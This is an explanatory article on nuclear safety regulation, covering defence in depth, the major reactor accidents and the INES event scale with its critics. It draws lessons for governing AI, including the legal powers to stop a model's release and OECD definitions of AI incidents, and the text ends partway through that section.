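# Lessons from nuclear safety regulation for AI: incident scales, independent peer review and operational safety missions

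## How nuclear power plants are kept safe, and by whom

Nuclear safety regulation consists of the laws, institutions and working practices that protect people and the environment from the radiation of civil nuclear plants. It has developed since the 1950s, mostly country by country, and three large accidents changed how it developed. Some of its practices now interest people who study how to govern artificial intelligence (AI). These include a public scale that rates the seriousness of events at a plant, and the custom of inviting outside experts to spend weeks inside an operating plant and criticise what they find. Both practices draw on the idea of safety culture, the shared attitudes and habits that determine whether an organisation gives safety the attention it needs.

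A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. The fragments are intensely radioactive and keep giving off heat after the chain reaction stops. This heat is 6 or 7 per cent of full power in the first moments and about half a per cent a day later, which for a large reactor is still some 15 megawatts. Switching a reactor off therefore does not make it safe. Staff have to control its power, cool its fuel and confine its radioactive material, and the last two tasks continue long after shutdown.

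### The division of work

The operator, the organisation licensed to run a plant, has the prime responsibility for its safety. This is the first of ten principles in *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006), the top-level safety standard of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna. The operator trains the staff, writes the procedures, verifies the design and controls the radioactive material and waste. It cannot delegate its responsibility for safety, which lasts as long as the plant does. Designers, manufacturers and contractors have their own duties, but these do not reduce the operator's. An organisation that runs a plant without a licence is still responsible for its safety.

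A national regulator licenses the operator, inspects the plant and can order it to shut down. In March 1987, for example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room staff had slept on duty. The plant stayed shut for about two years. The burden of proof lies with the operator, which under the IAEA principles may not build or start a plant until it has shown, to the regulator's satisfaction, that its safety measures are adequate. It has to repeat all or part of that demonstration later, as equipment ages, standards change and experience accumulates, and permission to continue depends on the result. The regulator needs legal authority, technical competence and money, and it must be free of undue pressure from the operator or anyone else.

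The IAEA has no such power over safety. It writes standards and offers reviews, and governments decide whether to use them, except that the standards bind states in operations that the agency assists. They also bind the agency in its own operations. The word "must" appears in nearly every paragraph of these documents, but it has legal force only where a national law or an international convention provides it. Many countries have written the standards into their regulations.

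Operators also review each other through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in the United States and the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) worldwide. Both are industry bodies, and neither can revoke a licence.

### Safety and safeguards

Outsiders often confuse the IAEA's safety work, which aims to prevent accidents, with its safeguards work, which checks whether a state is diverting nuclear material to weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons obliges states without such weapons to accept safeguards, so inspectors have a right to visit. They count uranium and plutonium and compare the count with what the state has declared. Safety reviewers come at a government's request and look at how people run a plant, which may have badly trained staff even if all its uranium is accounted for.

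Many calls for an "IAEA for AI" have safeguards in mind, at least in part. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) found that the proposals vary. They generally describe an institution that would set and monitor safety standards and spread the benefits of AI, and some add inspectors who would track advanced computer chips much as the IAEA tracks uranium. The cases the paper uses to test the model all involve breaches of arms treaties. Iran, for example, had run a secret nuclear programme, and the IAEA inspected, found a violation and reported it to the UN Security Council. The agency could not impose a penalty itself, and the settlement that followed weakened when the United States withdrew in 2018. Neither the safeguards side nor the safety side of the agency can halt a dangerous project. On the safety side, which covers event scales, plant reviews and safety culture, the agency relies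 on persuasion, and the power to compel stays with national regulators.

### Defence in depth

Engineers assume that equipment will break and that people will make mistakes. They therefore use several successive protections, an approach called defence in depth, so that one failure does not by itself cause harm. INSAG's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by a group of experts who advise the head of the IAEA, gives the standard account. It starts from physical barriers. In a typical water-cooled reactor, the uranium sits in ceramic pellets, which hold most of the radioactive fragments produced by fission. Thin metal tubes, called fuel cladding, enclose the pellets. The tubes stand in a thick steel reactor vessel, which forms a closed cooling circuit with its pipes. The containment, a strong and nearly leak-tight building, surrounds the circuit. There is also an emergency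 plan for people who live nearby.

Barriers alone are not enough, because a single accident can damage them one after another. Fuel that loses its cooling bursts its cladding, and the escaping steam and gas then put pressure on the containment. INSAG therefore describes five levels of defence, most of them meant to keep the barriers intact. The last column of the table traces an imagined crack in a cooling pipe through all five levels.

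| Level | Aim | Main means | A cracked cooling pipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, high quality in construction and operation | Good steel and regular inspection keep cracks rare |
| 2 | Detect failures and control abnormal operation | Control, limiting and surveillance systems | Instruments detect a leak, and staff shut the reactor down |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Engineered safety features, accident procedures | The pipe breaks, and emergency pumps send water to the core |
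| 4 | Control severe conditions and limit their consequences | Accident management | The pumps fail, and staff improvise cooling and protect the containment |
| 5 | Limit the harm from a large release | Off-site emergency response | Authorities shelter or evacuate residents and control food |

Prevention has priority in this scheme because a plant becomes less predictable the further it moves from normal operation. Most reactor accidents develop slowly, which helps at the later levels because staff often have time to work out what has gone wrong and restore a pump or find another source of water. According to INSAG, having several levels of protection does not justify running a plant while one of them is missing.

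The arrangement depends on independence. A safety layer is a protection, or group of protections, that can prevent an accident independently of the others, so two devices that fail together count as one layer at most. When several protections fail at once for a single reason, engineers call this a common cause failure. Suppose, for illustration, that an emergency pump fails once in every hundred times it has to start. Two pumps that fail independently will both fail once in ten thousand times. Now suppose that one failure in ten has a cause that disables every pump together, such as a flooded room or an error that one maintenance crew repeated on each machine. Both pumps will then fail about once in a thousand times, ten times as often as before, and a third pump of the same kind would barely help.

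Designers have two main ways to stop a single event from disabling all the backup equipment. They put duplicates in separate places, so that one fire or flood cannot reach them all, and they use equipment of different kinds, so that one design or maintenance error cannot disable all of it. Neither is always possible. For example, there is no independent second defence against the sudden rupture of a reactor vessel, so designers rely on choice of materials, periodic inspection and extra margins. INSAG also listed several things that probability studies measure poorly, including common cause effects, software reliability, some kinds of human error and the influence of a plant's organisation.

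### Three accidents

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped, and the reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve on the cooling circuit opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open. The control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the staff believed that it had closed. Another instrument seemed to show too much water in the circuit, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and coolant drained out through the valve for more than two hours. About half of the core melted. The containment held, and little radioactivity escaped. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the staff had also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was at low power and was not damaged, but the warning did not reach the people who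 needed it. INSAG concluded that the accident showed the importance of human factors, the interface between staff and machine, and learning from events at other plants. American operators founded INPO before the end of 1979.

The Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986, in Soviet Ukraine, began with a safety test. The staff of Unit 4 wanted to know whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators took over. To run the test, they disconnected the emergency cooling system and bypassed some of the automatic shutdown signals. They also let the reactor fall to a low power at which its design made it unstable, because more steam in the cooling channels increased the power. When they pressed the shutdown button, the graphite sections of the control rods at first added to the reaction. The power surged, and explosions destroyed the reactor, which had no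 full containment around it. The fire and radioactive releases lasted about ten days. INSAG, the IAEA's safety advisory group, first laid most of the blame on the operators, but in 1992 it shifted much of it to the reactor's design and the Soviet system of regulation. Ten years after the accident, INSAG wrote that it had shown what inadequate defence in depth can lead to, and why a country needs an effective regulator and a safety culture. The term "safety culture" came out of the inquiries into Chernobyl. Governments agreed conventions on early notification and mutual assistance within months of the accident, and operators from both sides of the Cold War founded WANO in 1989.

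Fukushima Daiichi, on the Pacific coast of Japan, is a textbook example of common cause failure. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid. The three reactors that were running shut down and the emergency diesel generators started. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company, had planned for a wave of less than 6 metres. The water disabled generators, switchgear and batteries together. Without power to cool them, the cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted over the following days, and hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings. One air-cooled generator, on higher ground, kept running and helped save Units 5 and 6. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the Japanese government told the IAEA in June 2011 that this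 lack of independence had hampered a quick response. The Mainichi newspaper later found that a body that carried out inspections for the state had copied an inspection manual from the manufacturer whose fuel it was checking. In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with a Nuclear Regulation Authority under the environment ministry.

Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud (2017), in *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation*, say that Fukushima confirmed the merits of defence in depth. They work for EDF, the French operator, and have an interest in that conclusion, but the documents give it some support. INSAG warned in 1996, fifteen years before the tsunami, that a flood could cause an accident and also disable the means of coping with it. The plant's operator and the Japanese regulator did not apply that principle to a wave as high as the one that struck. The method in the IAEA's *Assessment of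 Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses the same five levels of defence.

### Who can stop the release of an AI model

A nuclear operator must prove to a regulator that a reactor is safe before starting it. Neither American federal law nor the European Union's AI Act requires AI developers, the companies that train and release AI models, to do the same before releasing a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models at a given time. The EU comes closer to having a regulator that can intervene after release. The European Commission's AI Office has enforced the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). The Commission may request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it (European Commission, *Article 93*). It can also evaluate a model before release,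 and fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). On 11 September, a Commission spokesman publicly raised the possibility of a recall when a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

The American position is less settled. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before wider release. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to order Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals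 to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026). Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Such risks concern who might obtain a model, which is closer to nuclear safeguards than to reactor safety. By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) was describing the administration's unpublished framework for frontier models as a "de facto" licensing system.

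Congress has considered more direct powers. A July 2026 bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026), and a Senate draft would let the government block a model (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In mid-November, Londono (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026) still expected that any such law would have to survive a presidential veto. The United Kingdom, by contrast, founded what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 as a research and testing body, without the power to license a model or stop its release. Developers give the institute access to their models by agreement.

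## The INES scale: how a nuclear event gets its rating

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) rates events from 0 to 7 by their significance for nuclear or radiation safety. Experts convened by the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency drew it up in 1990, using existing French and Japanese scales as models. Several accidents in the 1980s had attracted the world's press, and officials wanted a way to describe such events that would mean the same thing in every country. INES at first covered only nuclear power plants, but later editions extended it to the rest of the civil nuclear industry, radiation sources in hospitals and factories, and the transport of radioactive material. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) contains the rules and more than fifty worked examples.

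Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and Levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Events without safety significance get a 0, and events unrelated to radiation, such as a worker's fall from a ladder, get no rating. The designers aimed to make each level about ten times as severe as the one below, so the scale is logarithmic, like the magnitude scale for earthquakes. They also wanted to distinguish lesser events clearly from Chernobyl.

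| Level | Official name | Example | Ground for the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, Soviet Union, 1986 | Release of a significant part of the core's radioactive material |
| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 | Large release from the explosion of a waste tank |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 | Severe damage to the reactor core |
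| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 | Fatal radiation doses to workers |
| 3 | Serious incident | Vandellòs, Spain, 1989 | Near-accident after a fire knocked out safety systems |
| 2 | Incident | Atucha, Argentina, 2005 | A worker's dose above the annual limit |
| 1 | Anomaly | Theft of a moisture gauge | Loss of control over a weak radiation source |

### Three criteria

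Raters consider an event's effect on people and the environment, on the radiological barriers and controls inside the plant, and on defence in depth (the plant's successive protections). They assign a level for each, and the highest of the three is the event's rating.

For smaller events, the effect on people means the radiation dose they receive, measured in millisieverts (mSv). Natural background radiation gives most people two or three mSv a year. An event reaches Level 2 if a member of the public receives more than 10 mSv or a worker exceeds the legal annual limit. It reaches Level 3 if anyone receives more than ten times the workers' annual limit or suffers an injury such as a radiation burn. A death from radiation means at least Level 4. The rating rises by one level if ten or more people exceed a dose threshold, and by two if a hundred or more do. For injuries and deaths, it rises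 by one level if more than three people are affected and by two if more than thirty are. In an IAEA example, fifteen members of the public receive 20 mSv each, and their number raises the rating to Level 3 from the Level 2 that one such dose would mean. In Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987, four people died after scrap collectors broke open an abandoned radiotherapy source, and the number of deaths raised the rating from Level 4 to Level 5.

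The criterion for barriers and controls applies only to sites that hold enough radioactive material for a large release, such as power reactors and reprocessing plants. It is meant to cover accidents like Three Mile Island, where much of the fuel melted and only the containment systems separated it from the surrounding area. Nobody outside the plant could have received more than 0.8 mSv, the workers' doses stayed within their limits, and the release was far too small for Level 4. The effects on people would have justified a low rating at most, and defence in depth alone could not have raised it above Level 3. Under the barriers criterion, an accident that melts more than a few per cent of a power reactor's fuel is rated Level 5, even if all the radioactive material stays inside.

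### Large releases

For accidents that spread a lot of radioactive material outdoors, the rating depends on the size of the release. Doses would be a poor guide because they depend on the weather and the authorities' response. The IAEA illustrates this with a plant where half the fuel rods fail and the police promptly evacuate everyone within two kilometres. Nobody receives as much as 1 mSv, so the accident would be rated 0 by dose, but the size of the release puts it at Level 4.

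A release is a mixture of substances, and a given amount of one may do thousands of times as much harm as the same amount of another. INES therefore converts every substance into the quantity of iodine-131 that would give people the same dose. The choice of iodine was, as the IAEA admits, somewhat arbitrary, but iodine is usually one of the more important substances in a release from a reactor. The conversion factor for a substance comes from adding two doses to an adult, one from breathing the passing cloud and one from spending 50 years on ground where the material has settled:

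factor = (breathing rate × dose per unit inhaled + settling speed × 50-year dose from the ground) ÷ the same sum for iodine-131

For the same concentration in the air, iodine-131 gives about 2.4 units of dose through breathing and 2.7 from the ground, or 5.1 in all. It has a half-life of eight days, so it soon disappears. Caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years and gives about 13 units through breathing and 195 from the ground, or 208 in all. This is about 40 times the dose from iodine-131, so caesium-137 has a factor of about 40. Strontium-90 has a factor of 20 and plutonium-239 a factor of 10,000. Noble gases such as xenon count as zero because they disperse without settling. The calculation leaves out contaminated food because it assumes the authorities will keep people from eating it.

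The next table gives amounts in terabecquerels (TBq), where one TBq is a trillion radioactive decays per second. The Level 4 case is the imagined evacuation. The others are based on real accidents, but the IAEA slightly changed some details for teaching.

| Level | Release, as iodine-131 | Example | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Tens of TBq to about 500 | Fuel failure with evacuation | 2 iodine + 1 caesium × 40 = 42 |
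| 5 | About 500 to 5,000 TBq | Windscale fire, England, 1957 | 500–700 iodine + 20–40 caesium × 40 = 1,300–2,300 |
| 6 | About 5,000 to 50,000 TBq | Kyshtym, 1957 | 1,000 strontium × 20 + 13 caesium × 40 = about 20,500 |
| 7 | More than about 50,000 TBq | Chernobyl, 1986 | 1.8 million iodine + 85,000 caesium × 40 + 10,000 strontium × 20 = 5.4 million |

The thresholds are approximate because early estimates of a release are rough. Level 7 has no upper limit, and Chernobyl's release was about 100 times the level 7 threshold.

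### Counting the remaining safety layers

Most events at nuclear plants harm nobody and release no radioactive material. If INES rated only actual consequences, the loss of every emergency generator could get the same rating of 0 as a blown fuse. Its designers therefore decided at the outset to rate potential consequences as well.

The IAEA has three versions of this method: one for transport and radiation sources, one for power reactors in operation, and one for everything else, including power reactors that are shut down. The last is the easiest to follow. It begins with the maximum potential consequences, meaning the worst accident that was physically possible if every relevant protection had failed. For a power reactor, that accident would be rated Level 5 to 7, even during a shutdown, because the fuel contains so much radioactive material. For a research reactor of about one megawatt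 or less, it would be rated no higher than Level 4.

The raters then count the independent safety layers that were still in place. A layer should fail no more than about once in a hundred times the plant needs it. Two pumps that can each do the whole job count as two layers, unless they share a power supply or other support that has no backup. An inspection round counts as a layer only if someone can also correct what the inspector finds. Some layers, such as a sound reactor vessel, are so reliable that one is enough for a rating of 0. If a problem develops so slowly that staff could choose among many remedies, the available time also counts as a highly reliable layer.

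The basic rating comes from this table:

| Remaining safety layers | Worst possible accident: Levels 5–7 | Worst possible accident: Levels 3–4 | Worst possible accident: Levels 1–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

An event that has only made an accident more likely can be rated no higher than level 3. Some events get a 0 without any counting. If engineers expect a fault of that kind during the plant's life, and every system that should cope with it does so, the event is rated 0 because the plant has worked as designed.

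Raters can then add one level for a common cause failure, inadequate procedures or a weak safety culture. These faults can undermine several layers at once, and a count of failed equipment may not reveal them. The increase is one level at most, however many faults are present. It cannot take the rating above the ceiling, and it can reach the ceiling only if one more failure would have led to an accident. Raters also may not count the same fault twice, once as a missing layer and again as an additional factor. For example, in 2006 a voltage surge at Forsmark in Sweden prevented two of the four emergency diesel generators from supplying power. The cooling was still more than sufficient, and the basic rating was 1. The final rating was 2 because investigators found that the same surge could easily have disabled all four generators.

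If a part is cracked or corroded but has not failed, raters first work out what the rating would have been if it had broken, then reduce that rating according to how likely a break was. The corrosion that inspectors found in the lid of the Davis-Besse reactor in 2002 was still rated Level 3.

For an operating power reactor, the method compares the protections that remained with the likelihood of an event that would need them. In one example, ice blocked a plant's water intake, and a reactor ran at power for about an hour with no emergency source of electricity on site. The connection to the public grid held during that hour but failed shortly afterwards, by which time two emergency generators were back in service. The event was rated Level 3 because engineers expect grid losses to happen, and for that hour the reactor had no defence against one.

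### One event from start to finish

The IAEA describes a reactor that had been out of operation for about 16 months. Its fuel still gave off a little heat, which a cooling circuit carried away. Faulty maintenance cut the power to part of the protection system, and the valves that fed the cooling circuit closed automatically. Another crew had already disconnected the alternative power supply to work on it. The reactor had no cooling for about six hours, and its water warmed by 0.3°C an hour, less than 2°C in total.

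The raters first look for actual consequences. There was no release, dose or damage to the fuel, so the event rates 0 on the criteria for people and for barriers. They then assess defence in depth. The worst possible accident at a shutdown power reactor belongs to Levels 5 to 7, so they use the first column of the ratings table. Although the cooling was lost, the water heated very slowly. Water that began at 30°C, for instance, would have needed almost ten days to boil, and in that time the staff could have restored the power, repaired the circuit or brought in water by another route. The delay counts as a highly reliable safety layer, so the basic rating is 0 rather than the 3 that would apply if no layer remained. Finally, the raters consider additional factors. They add one level because the maintenance had taken the reactor outside its authorised operating limits, which is a sign of a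 weak safety culture, and the final rating is Level 1.

The manual then gives a variant in which the reactor had stopped recently. Its fuel would have been much hotter, so the delay would not have counted as a safety layer. Two layers would have remained, because the staff could still restore the power supply or use other systems to restore cooling. The table gives Level 2 for this. The bad maintenance does not raise the rating to Level 3, because one further failure would still not have caused an accident.

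In two more of the examples, a false pressure signal closed the cooling valves at plants of identical design. Both events would have looked much the same in the control room, where the staff noticed the alarm and reopened the valves before the temperature left its permitted range. One reactor had been shut down for a week and sat under a large volume of water, so the staff had ten hours to respond, and the event was rated 0. The other had only just shut down and would have reached an unacceptable temperature in about an hour, so that event was rated 3.

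The IAEA acknowledges that the method depends on judgement, and even the manual contains slips. In one example, a radioactive liquid enters an unshielded pipe. The manual gives a worker's dose as 350 mSv but rates the event at Level 0. Annual limits for workers are usually between 20 and 50 mSv, so a dose of 350 mSv would mean at least Level 2. The figure is probably a misprint, because the dose rate in the area was 350 mSv an hour and everybody left at once.

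### Who rates, and what a rating is not for

The country where the event happens normally rates it. Each participating country appoints a national officer, who posts the rating and a short description on an IAEA website. The IAEA encourages countries to do this within 24 hours, if they can, for every event at Level 2 or above and for any other event that attracts international interest. The arrangement is voluntary and does not replace formal systems for reporting events to a regulator. When the facts are uncertain, the country should issue a provisional rating based on what has happened so far. It should later issue a final rating and explain any difference.

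The manual also limits INES to civil activities, although two of its own examples, Windscale and Kyshtym, were military sites. INES does not apply to the effects of medical treatment on patients, or to sabotage and other malicious acts, even when they cause the same physical damage as an accident. Authorities should not use a rating to decide whether to evacuate people, because they have separate emergency classifications for that. An evacuation should not raise the rating either, because some countries take precautions that the size of the release does not justify.

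The IAEA considers it inappropriate to compare the safety of plants, companies or countries by the ratings of their events. Countries differ in which minor events they make public, and raters differ slightly in how they separate Level 0 from Level 1. Events at Level 2 and above are so few that their yearly totals vary by chance.

### Fukushima moves from 5 to 7

On 18 March 2011, a week after the tsunami, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency issued its provisional ratings for Fukushima Daiichi. *Fukushima-Daiichi Events Provisionally Rated INES Level 5* (Dalton, 2011) reported a 5 for the damage to the reactors and a 3 for Unit 4, where the spent fuel pool had lost coolant. According to NucNet's *Fukushima Daiichi INES Rating Increased to Level 7*, Units 1, 2 and 3 were each rated 5 separately. On 12 April the agency replaced the three 5s with a single provisional 7 for all three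 reactors. The IAEA (2011) confirmed the new rating the same day.

The grounds for a 7 were strong. Kyodo News' *Japan ups Fukushima nuke crisis severity to 7, same as Chernobyl* (2011) reported that two Japanese government bodies had estimated the release at 370,000 and 630,000 TBq. The European Nuclear Society reported 130,000 TBq of iodine-131 and 6,100 TBq of caesium-137. Multiplying the caesium by 40 and adding the iodine gives 374,000 TBq, which is close to the lower estimate and more than seven times the threshold for Level 7. Combining the reactors probably made no difference to the level, since an equal share for each would be about 125,000 TBq, still above the threshold.

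Physics Today's *Japan raises nuclear crisis level to 7* (2011) attributed the higher rating to new data on the release; conditions at the plant had not worsened. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan worried that many people would misunderstand the news, so its *Comments on INES level 7 tentative estimation for Fukushima-Daiichi Accident* pointed out that radiation around the site was gradually falling. The economy ministry (METI), which the nuclear agency was part of, stressed in its *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011) that the release was about a tenth of Chernobyl's.

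Provisional ratings are meant for this situation, and the INES manual expects countries to revise them. Still, Fukushima's provisional rating of 5 stood for 25 days, although the estimates that led to the 7 concerned radiation released at the start of the accident. The public therefore heard that Fukushima had the same rating as Chernobyl when the danger was already receding. Core damage can justify a 5 within days, but a 6 or 7 based on a release has to wait until somebody has estimated the size of the release.

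The comparison with Chernobyl also exposed the scale's lack of levels above 7. If the tenfold steps continued above Level 7, that level would end at 500,000 TBq and Level 8 at 5 million TBq. Chernobyl, at 5.4 million TBq, would just reach Level 9. Fukushima would be a 7 on the lower official estimate and an 8 on the higher one.

### Smythe's magnitude scale

David Smythe, a retired professor of geophysics at the University of Glasgow, thought INES needed replacing. In *An objective nuclear accident magnitude scale for quantification of severe and catastrophic* (2011), he argued that INES confuses magnitude with intensity, which seismologists treat as separate measures. An earthquake's magnitude measures the earthquake itself and has one value, while its intensity measures the shaking at a particular place and varies by location. Level 5 of INES supports his argument, since it includes Windscale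 because of a radioactive release, Goiânia because of four deaths and Three Mile Island because of a melted core, and a reader who knows only the rating can't tell which of these happened.

Smythe proposed a scale that uses only the release into the air outside the site:

M = log10(20 × R)

Here R is the release in terabecquerels of iodine-131 equivalent. The factor of 20 aligns the results with INES, because a release of 500 TBq, the top of Level 4, gives log10(10,000) = 4. Level 5 therefore corresponds to magnitudes between 4 and 5. The magnitude scale has decimals and no upper limit, so it separates Chernobyl, at 8.0, from Fukushima, at 7.5 based on a later, higher estimate of its release.

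Smythe calculated magnitudes for 33 accidents, 20 of them at Sellafield in England, the site that includes Windscale. Small accidents were more common than large ones, in a regular pattern like that of earthquakes. But none had a magnitude between 5.2 and 7.3, and four were above that gap: Chernobyl, Three Mile Island (7.9), Fukushima and Kyshtym (7.3). Smythe inferred that an accident that approaches magnitude 5 is likely to escalate into a catastrophe, and that the world should expect a catastrophe every 12 to 15 years.

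The figure of 7.9 for Three Mile Island is puzzling, because it makes an accident with almost no measurable dose to the public nearly equal to Chernobyl. Smythe (2011) explains the figure in *Appendix*. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the release at 10 megacuries, an older unit. Smythe believed that this was much too low and used 100 megacuries, which is 3.7 million TBq. The calculation is then log10(20 × 3,700,000) = 7.9. The official estimate of the release would still give 6.9.

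Neither calculation includes the conversion to iodine-131 that the formula requires. Nearly all of the radioactivity released from Three Mile Island was in noble gases, which count as zero. The usual estimate for iodine is about 15 curies, or 0.6 TBq, which gives a magnitude of about 1. A hundred times as much iodine would give a magnitude of about 3. Smythe did exclude the noble gases for Tokaimura, which reduced a release of about 160 TBq to 2 TBq of iodine and gave a magnitude of 1.6. He later defended the Three Mile Island figure in *Nuclear accidents*. He argued that magnitude need not match harm and that American authorities had suppressed evidence of cancers near the plant, but neither argument addresses the missing conversion.

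Smythe's figure for Kyshtym has a similar problem. He used a release of one million TBq, again without showing a conversion, and described the accident as poorly quantified. The IAEA's figure of about 20,500 TBq gives a magnitude of 5.6, which is inside the supposed gap. Only Chernobyl and Fukushima would then remain above the gap, and two accidents are weak evidence for a separate class of runaway disasters. Smythe was also wrong to present Windscale's magnitude of 4.6 as lower than its INES level of 5, because his own alignment puts 4.6 in the middle of the Level 5 range.

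These errors do not affect the distinction between magnitude and intensity, or the case for a scale without a ceiling. The greater problem is that a scale based on releases leaves out events that released nothing. Zero has no logarithm, so Forsmark and the plant with the frozen water intake would have no magnitude. Three Mile Island, despite its melted core, would rank below several minor leaks at Sellafield.

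Smythe also objected that the IAEA cannot judge nuclear power's failures impartially because it has a statutory aim of promoting nuclear power. The agency does have that aim, though he was wrong to call it a trade association, since its members are governments. However, national authorities assign the ratings, not the IAEA. They can have conflicts of interest too, as the Japanese agency's lack of independence shows.

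### Ratings and the cost of accidents

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, tested INES ratings against the cost of accidents. They collected 174 accidents between 1946 and 2014 that had killed at least one person or caused at least $50,000 of property damage. For each they estimated the total cost in 2013 dollars, including clean-up, evacuation, lost production, fines and legal claims, and added $6 million for every death. They could find INES ratings for only 72 of the 174. The share with ratings ranged from 74 per cent in Western Europe to 20 per cent in North America.

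They then fitted a straight line to the ratings and the logarithm of the cost in millions of dollars:

log10(cost) = 0.64 + 0.43 × INES level

A slope of 0.43 means that cost rose by a factor of about 2.7 with each level. If it had risen tenfold, the slope would be 1. The difference in cost between Level 3 and Level 4 events was not statistically significant. The line predicts a cost of about $4.5 billion for an accident at Level 7, the top of the scale, but Fukushima cost roughly 35 times that. Fukushima would have needed a rating of 10.6 to fit the line.

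INES does not rate cost, as Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge, so the poor fit is a less serious problem than it looks. A fire that destroys a turbine can be very expensive and still get a 0 if it never threatens the reactor, while a near miss can get a 3 and cost almost nothing. The database leaves out near misses below the $50,000 threshold, which probably makes the line somewhat flatter than it would otherwise be. The missing ratings are a more serious problem. Ratings that cover two accidents in five cannot show how often Level 3 events happen, and the paper's call to rate all accidents does not depend on how ratings relate to cost.

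Wheatley and colleagues also compared INES with Smythe's magnitudes and concluded that the ratings for large releases were too low. They found that the same four accidents formed a statistically distinct extreme group, which they called "dragon-kings". Both results used Smythe's values for the 33 accidents, including 7.9 for Three Mile Island and 7.3 for Kyshtym. They are therefore no more reliable than those values, though the study's result on cost does not depend on them.

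### A scale for communication

The main reply to all these criticisms is that INES is for communication, not measurement. Both the manual and the American Nuclear Society's *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?* call it a communication tool. On this view, the scale only has to help an official put an event in context quickly, and using one whole number for very different kinds of event is a reasonable compromise. The reply works well against the study of costs and the demand for decimals. It also explains why near misses belong on the scale, since people want to know how close an accident came.

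The evidence is less favourable on how well INES communicates with the public. *A disastrous piece of risk communication?*, a commentary from Understanding Uncertainty, a Cambridge University programme on the public understanding of risk, noted that Level 7 has a technical definition, which is a quantity of radioactivity, and a public one, which refers to "widespread health and environmental effects". The INES manual advises officials to use plain language and state the confirmed consequences. But on 12 April 2011 the Japanese ministry gave its estimates in terabecquerels and left out the likely effects on health, so the public received a technically correct rating as an unexplained claim about harm.

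The logarithmic steps may also confuse the public. The American Nuclear Society's *The RAIN scale* (2025), a critique of a newer radiation scale modelled partly on INES, argues that the public does not readily understand such scales. Someone who takes the numbers at face value will think a Level 6 accident is twice as bad as a Level 3 incident, but the designers intended it to be about a thousand times as bad. Three years before Fukushima, many people had not heard of INES, which the IAEA Bulletin (2008) described as lingering in "relative obscurity".

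## Severity scales for AI incidents

Anyone who wants to rate the severity of AI incidents first has to decide which events to count. The designers of INES had little trouble with this because every nuclear event involved radioactive material, but AI systems play a part in events as different as a car crash, a refused loan and a stolen password.

### What counts as an AI incident

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, proposed definitions of AI incidents and hazards in 2024 after more than 18 months of discussion among experts and officials. *Name it to tame it*, its summary of that work, defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the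 environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident.

The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) also defines serious AI incidents, which involve a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society, perhaps beyond its ability to cope. The definitions contain no figures, so a country that adopts them has to decide how much harm is serious.

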